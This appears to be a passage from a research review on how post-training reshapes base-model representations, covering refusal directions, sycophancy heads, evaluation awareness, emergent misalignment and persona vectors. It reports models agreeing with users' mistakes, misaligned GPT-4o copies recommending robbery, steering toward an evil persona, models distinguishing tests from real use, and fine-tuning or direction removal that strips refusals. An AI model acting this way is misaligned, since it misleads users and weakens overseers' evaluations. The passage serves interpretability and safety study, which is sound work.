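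Llama 3.1's base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" is mainly the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests that it answered. This can make the cosine between the base and chat models' measured refusal directions low even if both models represent refusal in the same direction. Suppose both represent harm along the first axis and refusal along the second. In the base model, harmful requests move the activation 10 units along the harm axis, and the one in five that it refuses also move it 5 units along the refusal axis, so the mean difference is (10, 1). In the chat model, the mean difference at the end of the template is (2, 20). The cosine between the two mean differences is 40 / (10.05 × 20.10) = 0.2.

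Du and colleagues also took the three Llama directions from different token positions, though all from layer 11. They used the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. The base model's prompt added only a line break and an "Assistant:" label after the request, so its fourth-from-last token is at or near the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found harm represented. The instruct model's direction comes from the end of the template, where they found refusal represented. The low cosine may result partly from comparing a harm direction with a refusal direction.

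I don't think this explains everything. Harm steering worked on Llama 3, so if the base direction were simply a harm direction, adding it to Llama 3.1's instruct model should have caused many refusals. It caused only 8% refusals. For Gemma, both directions came from the last token at layer 23, and the base direction still failed, though the last tokens differed because the base and chat prompts ended differently. A test with one prompt format and a fixed position in both models would show how much of the gap remains.

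Comparing single directions can also miss what two models have in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions in chat models that lead to refusals in different styles. If post-training changed which of these was most effective, the cosine similarity between the base and post-trained models' most effective directions would be low, even if post-training had created no new direction.

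Checkpoints from one developer show more clearly when refusal directions arise. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed OLMo from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to the final instruct model, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and its refusal direction had a negligible effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the prompts and had an effective refusal direction, which was closely aligned with the final model's across layers.

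The later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, mostly changed how much refusal depended on the direction. Removing it had a much smaller effect on the SFT checkpoint than on the later ones. Du and colleagues' table shows the same pattern: removing the SFT model's own direction left 79% refusals, and removing the instruct model's left 1%. The OLMo result is a simpler explanation for their anomaly than a general readiness to refuse, though it comes from a different model family and doesn't explain the 85%. OLMo's base model also lacks the working direction that Kissane and colleagues' results suggest for Qwen and Gemma, perhaps because Qwen and Gemma were pretrained on more assistant-like text.

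### Whether further training changes the harm direction

If harm and refusal are separate, training could remove refusals without changing the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests that weren't in the training set, but the harm signal at the end of the request hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly affects the style of the response, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds.

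*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a much larger internal change in code models. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, their harm-related directions differed from those of the original aligned model by an average of 54.4° (cosine 0.58). A fine-tuning method designed to preserve refusals reduced the angle to 20.4° (cosine 0.94).

Both findings may be true. The score that Zhao and colleagues used measures whether a request's activation is closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. If they recomputed these averages in the fine-tuned model, the averages could rotate together without changing the score. A model can keep separating harmful from harmless requests while the direction that separates them changes, and a monitor built on the old direction would then gradually stop working. The amount and kind of training may also matter, since a few hundred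 examples is a small training set.

Ordinary safety training may also do more than connect harm to refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared pretrained and aligned models and concluded that alignment both adds a gate that leads to refusals and reorganises how the model encodes harmfulness. In models with full alignment training, the ability to write harmful text was more separate from other abilities. Mistral's instruct model, which had no explicit safety training, didn't show this separation. The study examined how models produce harmful text, and they might recognise harmful requests differently.

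### Toxicity in GPT-2 after DPO

An early and much-cited example of the idea that training covers up an ability without removing it comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer base model, write less toxic text. They trained it on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. DPO reduced the average toxicity score on prompts that invite abuse from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

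Before DPO, a linear probe for toxic comments (94% accurate) was used to find MLP neurons whose output vectors push the model towards insults and swearing. These vectors were still there after DPO. Every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, but the comparisons of whole models showed that a cosine that high is weak evidence by itself. The change in activity was more informative, as the toxic neurons had become much less active on the same prompts.

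Lee and colleagues traced this to a small, consistent shift that earlier layers add to the residual stream, which moves the activations out of the region where the toxic neurons switch on. Many of the shifts came from inactive neurons, which in GPT-2 output a small negative number instead of exactly zero. If that number is −0.05 and DPO moves the neuron's output vector by −0.02 along some direction, the neuron adds an extra 0.001 along that direction. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer did the same, they would add 4.1 in total, even though no individual weight had changed much. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

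*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from lower activity in toxic neurons. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each pretrained model to their post-DPO activity produced only 2.5% to 24% of that reduction, depending on the model. The toxic vectors survived training, but most of DPO's effect must come from changes in other neurons.

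## Whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it answers

In Lee and colleagues' study of GPT-2, DPO left the toxic vectors in place but changed how often the model used them. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, post-training in general should likewise change only how a model turns its representations into answers. Laubrock tested this on judgements with known right answers, so a probe on the activations and the model's own answers could both be scored against them. The test compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, with their post-trained versions.

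### Sensitivity and criterion

A model can judge badly because its evidence doesn't separate the two classes, or because it is so biased towards one answer that it rarely gives the other. Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, measures these two faults separately.

Laubrock asked each model whether a human or an AI had written a text, and took as its score log P("AI") − log P("human"). Sensitivity, written d′, depends only on how the scores order the texts:

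d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. The function z gives the point on a standard normal curve below which a given share of the curve lies, so an AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0 and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1. The criterion measures the lean towards one answer:

c = −½ × [z(share of AI texts called AI) + z(share of human texts called AI)]

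A model that labels 16% of AI texts and 2% of human texts as AI has a criterion of about 1.5, which means it leans strongly towards answering "human".

Suppose three human texts score −6, −5 and −2, and three AI texts score −4, −3 and −1. Every score is negative, so the model answers "human" for all six texts and gets three right. But the AI text scores higher in seven of the nine possible human–AI pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78 and a d′ of 1.08. Adding 4.5 to every score would make five of the six answers right without changing d′. If the two sets of scores were swapped, d′ would be −1.08, and adding the same number to every score could not put the texts in the right order.

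Telling a model how many of the texts come from an AI should mainly move its criterion. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would add ln 16 = 2.77 to every score. The base models added 0.18 to 1.40 on average, while five of the six post-trained models added 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this difference is a matter of scale, because the post-trained models' scores also vary more from text to text.

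### Recognising AI-written text

Laubrock used three sets of German texts. The first had 300 chat messages by students and two AI models, each cut to 25 words. The second had 103 passages from local newspaper articles and AI-written counterparts, and the third had 238 textbook summaries, half of them by ChatGPT. Probes at the last prompt position, two thirds of the way through the network, reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the summaries.

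The models' own answers were much worse. The table gives d′ for each base model and its final post-trained version, both tested with the same plain prompt.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 | −0.45 |
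| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 | −0.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 | −0.06 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The results varied a lot between comparisons. Across three wordings of the prompt, the mean fall was 0.29, but sensitivity fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

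In the models whose developers released checkpoints between training stages, most of the fall happened during SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and ended at −0.44, and Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there.

Many of the d′ values are below zero, which a bias towards answering "human" can't explain. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI, although the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as stiff and formal, but didn't test this. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt raised d′ in most of the models tested, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base in all five comparisons.

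The probes seem to pick up ordinary cues of style that mean different things in different kinds of text. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe, and probes trained on the newspaper passages separated the chats the wrong way round in the Gemma and Qwen models. Because a model can represent these cues without representing that an AI wrote the text, the probe results don't establish that the models represent who wrote a text and answer otherwise.

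Other researchers can't rerun the authorship tests on the same texts. The students haven't yet been asked for permission to publish their messages, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. Laubrock also withholds the models' outputs for individual texts and shares only the code and summary tables. Other researchers therefore can't look for accidental differences between the human and AI texts, check the d′ values against the answers to individual texts, or examine the 14 articles that all the newspaper passages come from. Laubrock cannot rule out that some students used AI for their messages. AI coding agents helped write and run the analyses, which makes an outside check more valuable. Other researchers could still repeat the experiment on new texts, since the models are public.

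### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the main analyses on a public set of 748 pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The highest possible d′ on this set is 4.54, and a probe on each base model reached it.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers after SFT | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
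| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers of the four models that had judged negated statements poorly. The evidence from the Gemma models is weaker because their base versions put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements well before post-training, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse after it.

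On affirmative statements about assorted facts, post-training changed most models' answers only slightly. The base models' answers already scored close to the probes on these statements (1.79 against 2.15 in OLMo 2), so the models' answers were limited mostly by what they knew.

Another probe suggests that post-training changed more than the readout. Laubrock trained it on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it gave a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43, apparently because it tracked whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". After SFT, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05, so post-training had changed how negation and truth relate at the last prompt position. Du and colleagues' probes for Llama worked equally well before and after post-training, but the transfer tests described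 above included no negated statements.

### What 2,000 labelled examples did

Post-training might help one judgement and harm the other because of the training data. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search matched fixed word patterns, so it could have missed requests phrased in other ways.

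Laubrock tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of those conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. The labels were correct in one version and random in another. Laubrock trained only a small set of added weights and ran each version three times.

| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels | Official SFT model |
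|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels made the model good at judging news and textbook summaries but worse than chance on chats, seemingly because the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chats. Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answer to features the base model already had, and the model also relied on them for chats, where they led to wrong answers.

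The experiment shows that a small amount of training data can set the direction of the readout. It doesn't explain why ordinary post-training lowered sensitivity, because the model trained only on conversations stayed close to the base model, without the decline seen in the official SFT model. The conversation-only model was trained on 2% of the official data, so the decline may come from the remaining data or from the amount of training.

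### Combining layers from two checkpoints

Layer stitching shows which weights produce a change. It builds a hybrid model from the first layers of one checkpoint and the remaining layers of another. When both checkpoints come from the same base model, the activations can pass between them without translation.

On the textbook summaries, the hybrid's behavior depended mainly on its early layers, which suggests that post-training changed more than the last steps before the answer. Apertus has 32 layers. With the first 8 from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, the hybrid had a d′ of 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. With the first 8 from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, d′ fell to −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

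Laubrock located the repair of negated statements in somewhat higher layers, mostly 9 to 16. An Apertus hybrid that took its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model still judged these statements well (4.15), but the score fell to −0.94 when the first 16 layers came from the base model.

The hybrids don't always behave like a mixture of the two models. The SFT version of Apertus scored −0.04 on the summaries, so the hybrid, at −0.50, did worse than both original models. A hybrid with one SFT layer under the base layers scored 0.73, better than both. Hybrids behaved normally on a judgement that post-training had barely changed, but the models scored far from chance on it, and scores near chance are easier to disturb. Stitching therefore shows that the early weights are enough to produce the change, but not that the change happens there.

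### Patching between checkpoints

Early layers process both the text and the question about it, so stitching can't show where in the prompt the change takes effect. Laubrock therefore patched activations between the base and SFT checkpoints at selected positions.

At layer 16, swapping in the SFT model's activations for the text had no effect on the Apertus base model, whose d′ stayed at 0.43. Swapping in the SFT model's activations for the question after the text lowered d′ to −0.42. The reverse swap raised the SFT model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. The prompts had no chat template, so the importance of Gemma's template tokens may be one case of a more general tendency for post-training changes to concentrate at the positions where the model starts on the task.

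The result at layer 16 is not very surprising, because any difference between two checkpoints must eventually reach the last position, whatever caused it. Once the later positions have received the relevant information from the text, replacing the text's activations no longer matters. Swapping activations in the lower layers is a better test, and the models differ there.

On the textbook summaries, the text's activations accounted for none of the difference in OLMo 2 at any of the 12 layers tested, but in Apertus they accounted for roughly a quarter to a half of it at several of the first 12 layers. The instruction before the text, which already mentions humans and AI, accounted for part of the difference in both models.

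For negated statements, post-training changed the representation of the text itself, most of all in OLMo 2. Inserting the SFT model's activations for the statement alone at layer 12 of the base model transferred 82% of the repair, so the base model's upper layers could evidently use the new activations without being changed. The peak transfer was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The 19% understates how much Gemma 3 4B depended on the statement, since giving the post-trained model the base model's activations for it lowered d′ from 3.42 to 0.09.

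In these prompts the question came before the statement, so the model might have processed the statement differently because the task was already in its context. Laubrock repeated the test with the statement first. In OLMo 2, the statement's activations still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12, so SFT had changed how the model encodes a negated statement even when no question precedes it.

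### Attention heads behind sycophantic agreement

Researchers can also patch a single attention head, one of the units within a layer that move information between positions. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the heads that make an instruct model agree with a user's mistake. They took multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B's instruct model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the user names a wrong option. They then replaced one head's output at the last prompt token with its output from the run without the opinion:

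effect = (lead after the swap − lead with the opinion) / (lead without the opinion − lead with the opinion)

The lead is the model's raw score for the correct option minus its raw score for the wrong one. If the lead is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and −1.3 after the swap, the swap recovers 0.7 of the 6-point drop. The effect is 0.7 / 6 ≈ 0.12, so this head accounts for about 12% of the shift.

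Some early heads, in layers 0 to 16, write the user's opinion into the last position, and some late heads, from layer 17 on, retrieve the answer. Swapping the outputs of the four strongest early heads cut the agreement rate from 100% to 13.5%.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has most of the same heads.

| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Correlation of effects | Average effect, base | Average effect, instruct |
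|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 7 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Late, fetching the answer | 9 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Post-training strengthened the early heads and left the late ones almost unchanged. The increase is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the 0.12 is the average of the ten early heads that were strongest in the instruct model, and choosing heads this way favours that model. Across all early heads, the slope from base to instruct effects was 1.33.

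The base model also isn't trained to please a user. Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for both models, and compared them only on questions that met the selection rules for both. The shared heads may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow claims in the text, which post-training strengthened. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that post-training changes the last step, because both models fetch the answer in the same way and the difference arises several layers earlier.

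### How much of the representation stays the same

Laubrock also trained probes on one checkpoint's activations and tested them on the other's. At the positions of the text, probes for authorship lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average. The chats are a better test than the newspaper and textbook texts, whose probes were mostly at their maximum, where a loss is hard to see. The largest loss for the chats was 0.16. At the last prompt position, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network, so post-training had substantially rearranged the model's representations just before it answers. In some models, the information at this position also became harder to recover. Freshly trained probes for the textbook summaries lost 0.90 after post-training in Gemma 3 4B and 0.70 in OLMo 3.

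Activations can change even when a transfer succeeds. Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two sets of activations arrange the same inputs and is 1 when the arrangements match. At the text positions, it was at least 0.97 for the OLMo and Apertus models. For the Gemma models, its median was only 0.80 to 0.83, and it fell as low as 0.42 at mid-depth.

Results on evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, also show that having a representation is different from keeping it unchanged through post-training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction as the difference in means over 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluator. They used this direction to separate real chatbot requests from prompts from an honesty benchmark in the base, SFT,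 DPO and final reasoning versions of Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The direction already worked in the base models, worked better after SFT and then stayed about as good. SFT rotated it by 44 degrees in the smaller model (cosine similarity 0.72) and 34 degrees in the larger (0.83). Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 among the three post-trained versions. Some of the rotation may come from the chat template, which is unfamiliar to the base models, because the direction is taken from the last token. The requests and the benchmark prompts also differ in topic and style, which may make them easier to separate.

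Heidari and colleagues had another model rate how much each response showed awareness of being tested. The ratings correlated about as weakly with the direction as with a random one, but adding the direction to the activations did make the models express this awareness more often. They write in their abstract that this effect grew at every training stage, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it was strongest in the base version.

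Whether post-training preserves representations and changes the readout depends on which activations count as the representation. If only activations on the text itself count, this claim holds for authorship in OLMo 2, fails in part for Apertus in its lower layers, and fails badly for negated statements in OLMo 2. If activations after the text count too, it fails wherever Laubrock tested authorship probes on both checkpoints. These later activations combine the text with the question, and there is no sharp line there between representing an answer and reading it out. There is better evidence that the base model already contains usable information, though it covers only a handful of properties in models of at most 32 billion parameters.

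## Persona features already present in base models

Laubrock's tests used judgements with right answers. An assistant's character has no right answer, but we can still ask whether the base model could already portray that character or post-training built it. Researchers use "persona" loosely for any character or trait that a model can express in its text, such as a patient tutor or a cruel villain. The most detailed evidence that base models already represent personas comes from an experiment that made an assistant worse.

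### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The copies trained on correct advice did not become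 misaligned.

The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on undoing safety training. It also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than thousands of written answers. They suggest that general malice is easy to specify because the model may already represent it.

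### Finding the persona latents

They looked for that representation with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They trained it on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens from the pretraining distribution. The SAE therefore learned its latents from a model with no assistant training, although the pretraining text may have included conversations with earlier chatbots.

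They then applied the SAE to the post-trained GPT-4o and to its fine-tuned copies. Both sides of this comparison had gone through post-training, and only the dictionary came from the base model. The search had four steps:

1. For each latent, they averaged its activation over the test questions in a fine-tuned copy and subtracted its average in the original GPT-4o.
2. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned copies, and kept the top 1,000.
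3. They added each of these latents' decoder vectors to the original model's activations and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tuned the steering strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and selected the ten latents with the strongest effect.

The latents are numbered by their rank in the second step. The one with the strongest effect on misalignment is number 10, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona. Nine latents had larger increases, but none of them made the final list, so a large change in activity doesn't show that a latent causes the behaviour. These are the four strongest:

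| Latent | Web text that activates it most | Chat text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| 10, toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | Jailbreak prompts, and passages that users flag as offensive |
| 89, sarcastic advice | Long, satirical passages of bad advice | Sarcastic prompts, and answers written to be sarcastic |
| 31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | Requests for sarcastic articles, and the answers |
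| 55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Sarcastic role-play |

For example, a transcript of wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions activates the toxic persona latent, and a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace activates the sarcastic advice latent.

### Steering along the latents

Adding the toxic persona vector to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When asked for one wish, it chose unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the vector from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire latent did cause factual errors.

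The toxic persona latent distinguished the misaligned copies from the aligned ones perfectly. It became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The latent also separates jailbreak prompts that tell a model to adopt a lawless character from ordinary prompts (AUC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUC 0.93).

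Wang and colleagues also investigated why training on bad car advice would activate a toxic persona. They steered the original model along the toxic persona vector and measured its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad car advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening this direction, even if the model learns nothing about cars.

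In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest thinking of each training example as evidence about the character giving the answers. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the character is malicious, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a careful one to write insecure code. After three examples of insecure code the odds are even, and after five they are 100 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all fine-tuning as this kind of updating.

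### What a base-model dictionary shows and misses

Because the SAE was trained only on the base model, its toxic persona latent is good evidence that GPT-4o represented the speech of nasty characters before it became an assistant. Steering shows that the post-trained model's later layers turn the same direction into nasty answers. These results fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that narrow fine-tuning amplifies a persona learned in pretraining. The researchers didn't steer the base model, but there is little doubt that it can write villains.

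A dictionary of 2.1 million latents might contain a useful direction by chance. Shi and colleagues point out that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Among 2.1 million random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the best match to any given vector would have a cosine of about √(2 × ln 2,100,000 / 4,096) = 0.08. That is a poor match, so chance is unlikely to explain a latent that steers the model, separates the copies and activates on relevant texts. Running the same search with a nearly random dictionary would be a useful control.

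The dictionary's gaps matter more for comparing base and post-trained models, because a base-model SAE can miss or mislabel a feature that only the later model has. The search would therefore have attributed the misalignment to pretraining personas even if fine-tuning had also built something new. Marks and colleagues raise a related concern that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find mostly reused ones.

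The search also compares two assistants, GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning, so it can't show where GPT-4o's ordinary helpful character came from. Wang and colleagues note that a short, narrow fine-tuning run changes representations little and that studying longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

The results also suggest that the ten latents don't fully explain the misbehaviour. No copy's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern associated with any single latent. Some copies trained on human-written data gave a few misaligned and often nearly incoherent answers, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in those copies.

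### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the helpful character inside three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and jester, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. They used a judge model to discard answers that were out of character, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

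They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default character was almost at the consultant end. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a difference in means:

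Assistant Axis = mean activation (default answers) − mean of the role vectors

At the middle layer, this vector has a cosine above 0.71 with the first component in every model.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its own name. With this steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks.

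The models also drifted away from the assistant end without steering, especially in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature. Lu and colleagues limited this drift by setting a floor on the activation's position along the axis. With a floor of 5, they add 2 units of the axis vector to an activation at 3 and leave an activation at 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. Post-training apparently places the model in one part of a larger space of characters but doesn't reliably keep it there.

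### The axis in base models

In the first of two tests on base models, Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers the instruct model had written and repeated the analysis. The components were nearly identical to the instruct model's. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of characters, but both models were reading the same text. A ghost's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and style, so any model that represents those differences would probably give similar components. The test also doesn't show that the base model has a default position near the consultant end.

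In the second test, they took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

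Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The experiment supports the first part, because the base model's later layers turn the direction into recognisable helpful human characters. As with refusal directions, a base model can respond to a direction taken from its post-trained version even if it rarely uses that direction itself. Marks and colleagues write that the same axis exists in the base models, but the steering test alone cannot establish this.

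### Persona directions from early pretraining to the final model

Checkpoints from one model's training history avoid some of these problems. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, the prompts described a character called Alex, for example as someone intent on causing harm, and asked what Alex would do in a given situation. Each direction, or persona vector, is the difference between the model's mean activations on continuations that express the trait and on those that express its opposite.

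Usable trait vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, although humour barely emerged by the end. The researchers added vectors from the base checkpoints to the final instruct model, scaled to the usual length of its activations. A judge model's ratings showed that the answers moved towards the trait. Early vectors worked, and later ones generally worked better. A direction learned from stories about a cruel third person can therefore make an assistant answer cruelly in its own voice. This is expected if the assistant is built from characters that the base model knows.

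Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through every stage of post-training. Their transfer test does not fully support this, because several directions can push a model towards the same behaviour. The vectors from earliest in pretraining could steer the instruct model even though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Transfer also depends on the trait and the model. In Apertus 8B, vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the instruct version.

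SFT reduced the steering effect of only the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell at the DPO stage, when the preference data began to penalise harmful content. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe post-training as adjusting a persona's volume.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests a version of the volume idea by checking whether multiplying all of a model's persona effects by one number predicts the effects at the next training stage. For example, if the effects were 2, 4 and −1 before a stage, a multiplier of 1.8 would exactly predict effects of 3.6, 7.2 and −1.8 after it, but no single multiplier would predict 4, 2 and 1.

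In OLMo 3, DPO made the effects 1.8 times as large overall. Scaling all the earlier effects by the best single multiplier removed 73% of the error from assuming no change, and 78% in Tülu. A single multiplier fitted the change from the base model to SFT much less well. DPO therefore mainly amplified existing effects, while SFT changed their pattern more. The larger effects after DPO are consistent with the weaker steering towards evil, since a model can respond more strongly to personas in general and less to a harmful one.

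For the whole change from base to instruct model, a single multiplier removed 67% of the error in Qwen2.5 but only about 17% in Llama 3.1. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contain many conversations, which might explain part of this gap. If so, the base Qwen model would already have something close to the final assistant, while Llama would have had more to learn.

### Selecting a character or building one

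Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model. The GPT-4o latents and the OLMo vectors support this view for individual traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on instruction-tuned ones, although post-training changes how the emotions are arranged. These probes show that a base model represents emotional content, but not that it portrays a character with a stable emotional life.

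Changing the pretraining data is a more direct test. If post-training selects from existing characters, changing those characters should change the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the assistant behave better or worse, respectively. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) turns this into a training method. A generator writes short first-person reflections by a character with chosen values, and developers insert them throughout the pretraining documents after a special assistant marker. Post-training is then supposed to attach the assistant to this character rather than create one.

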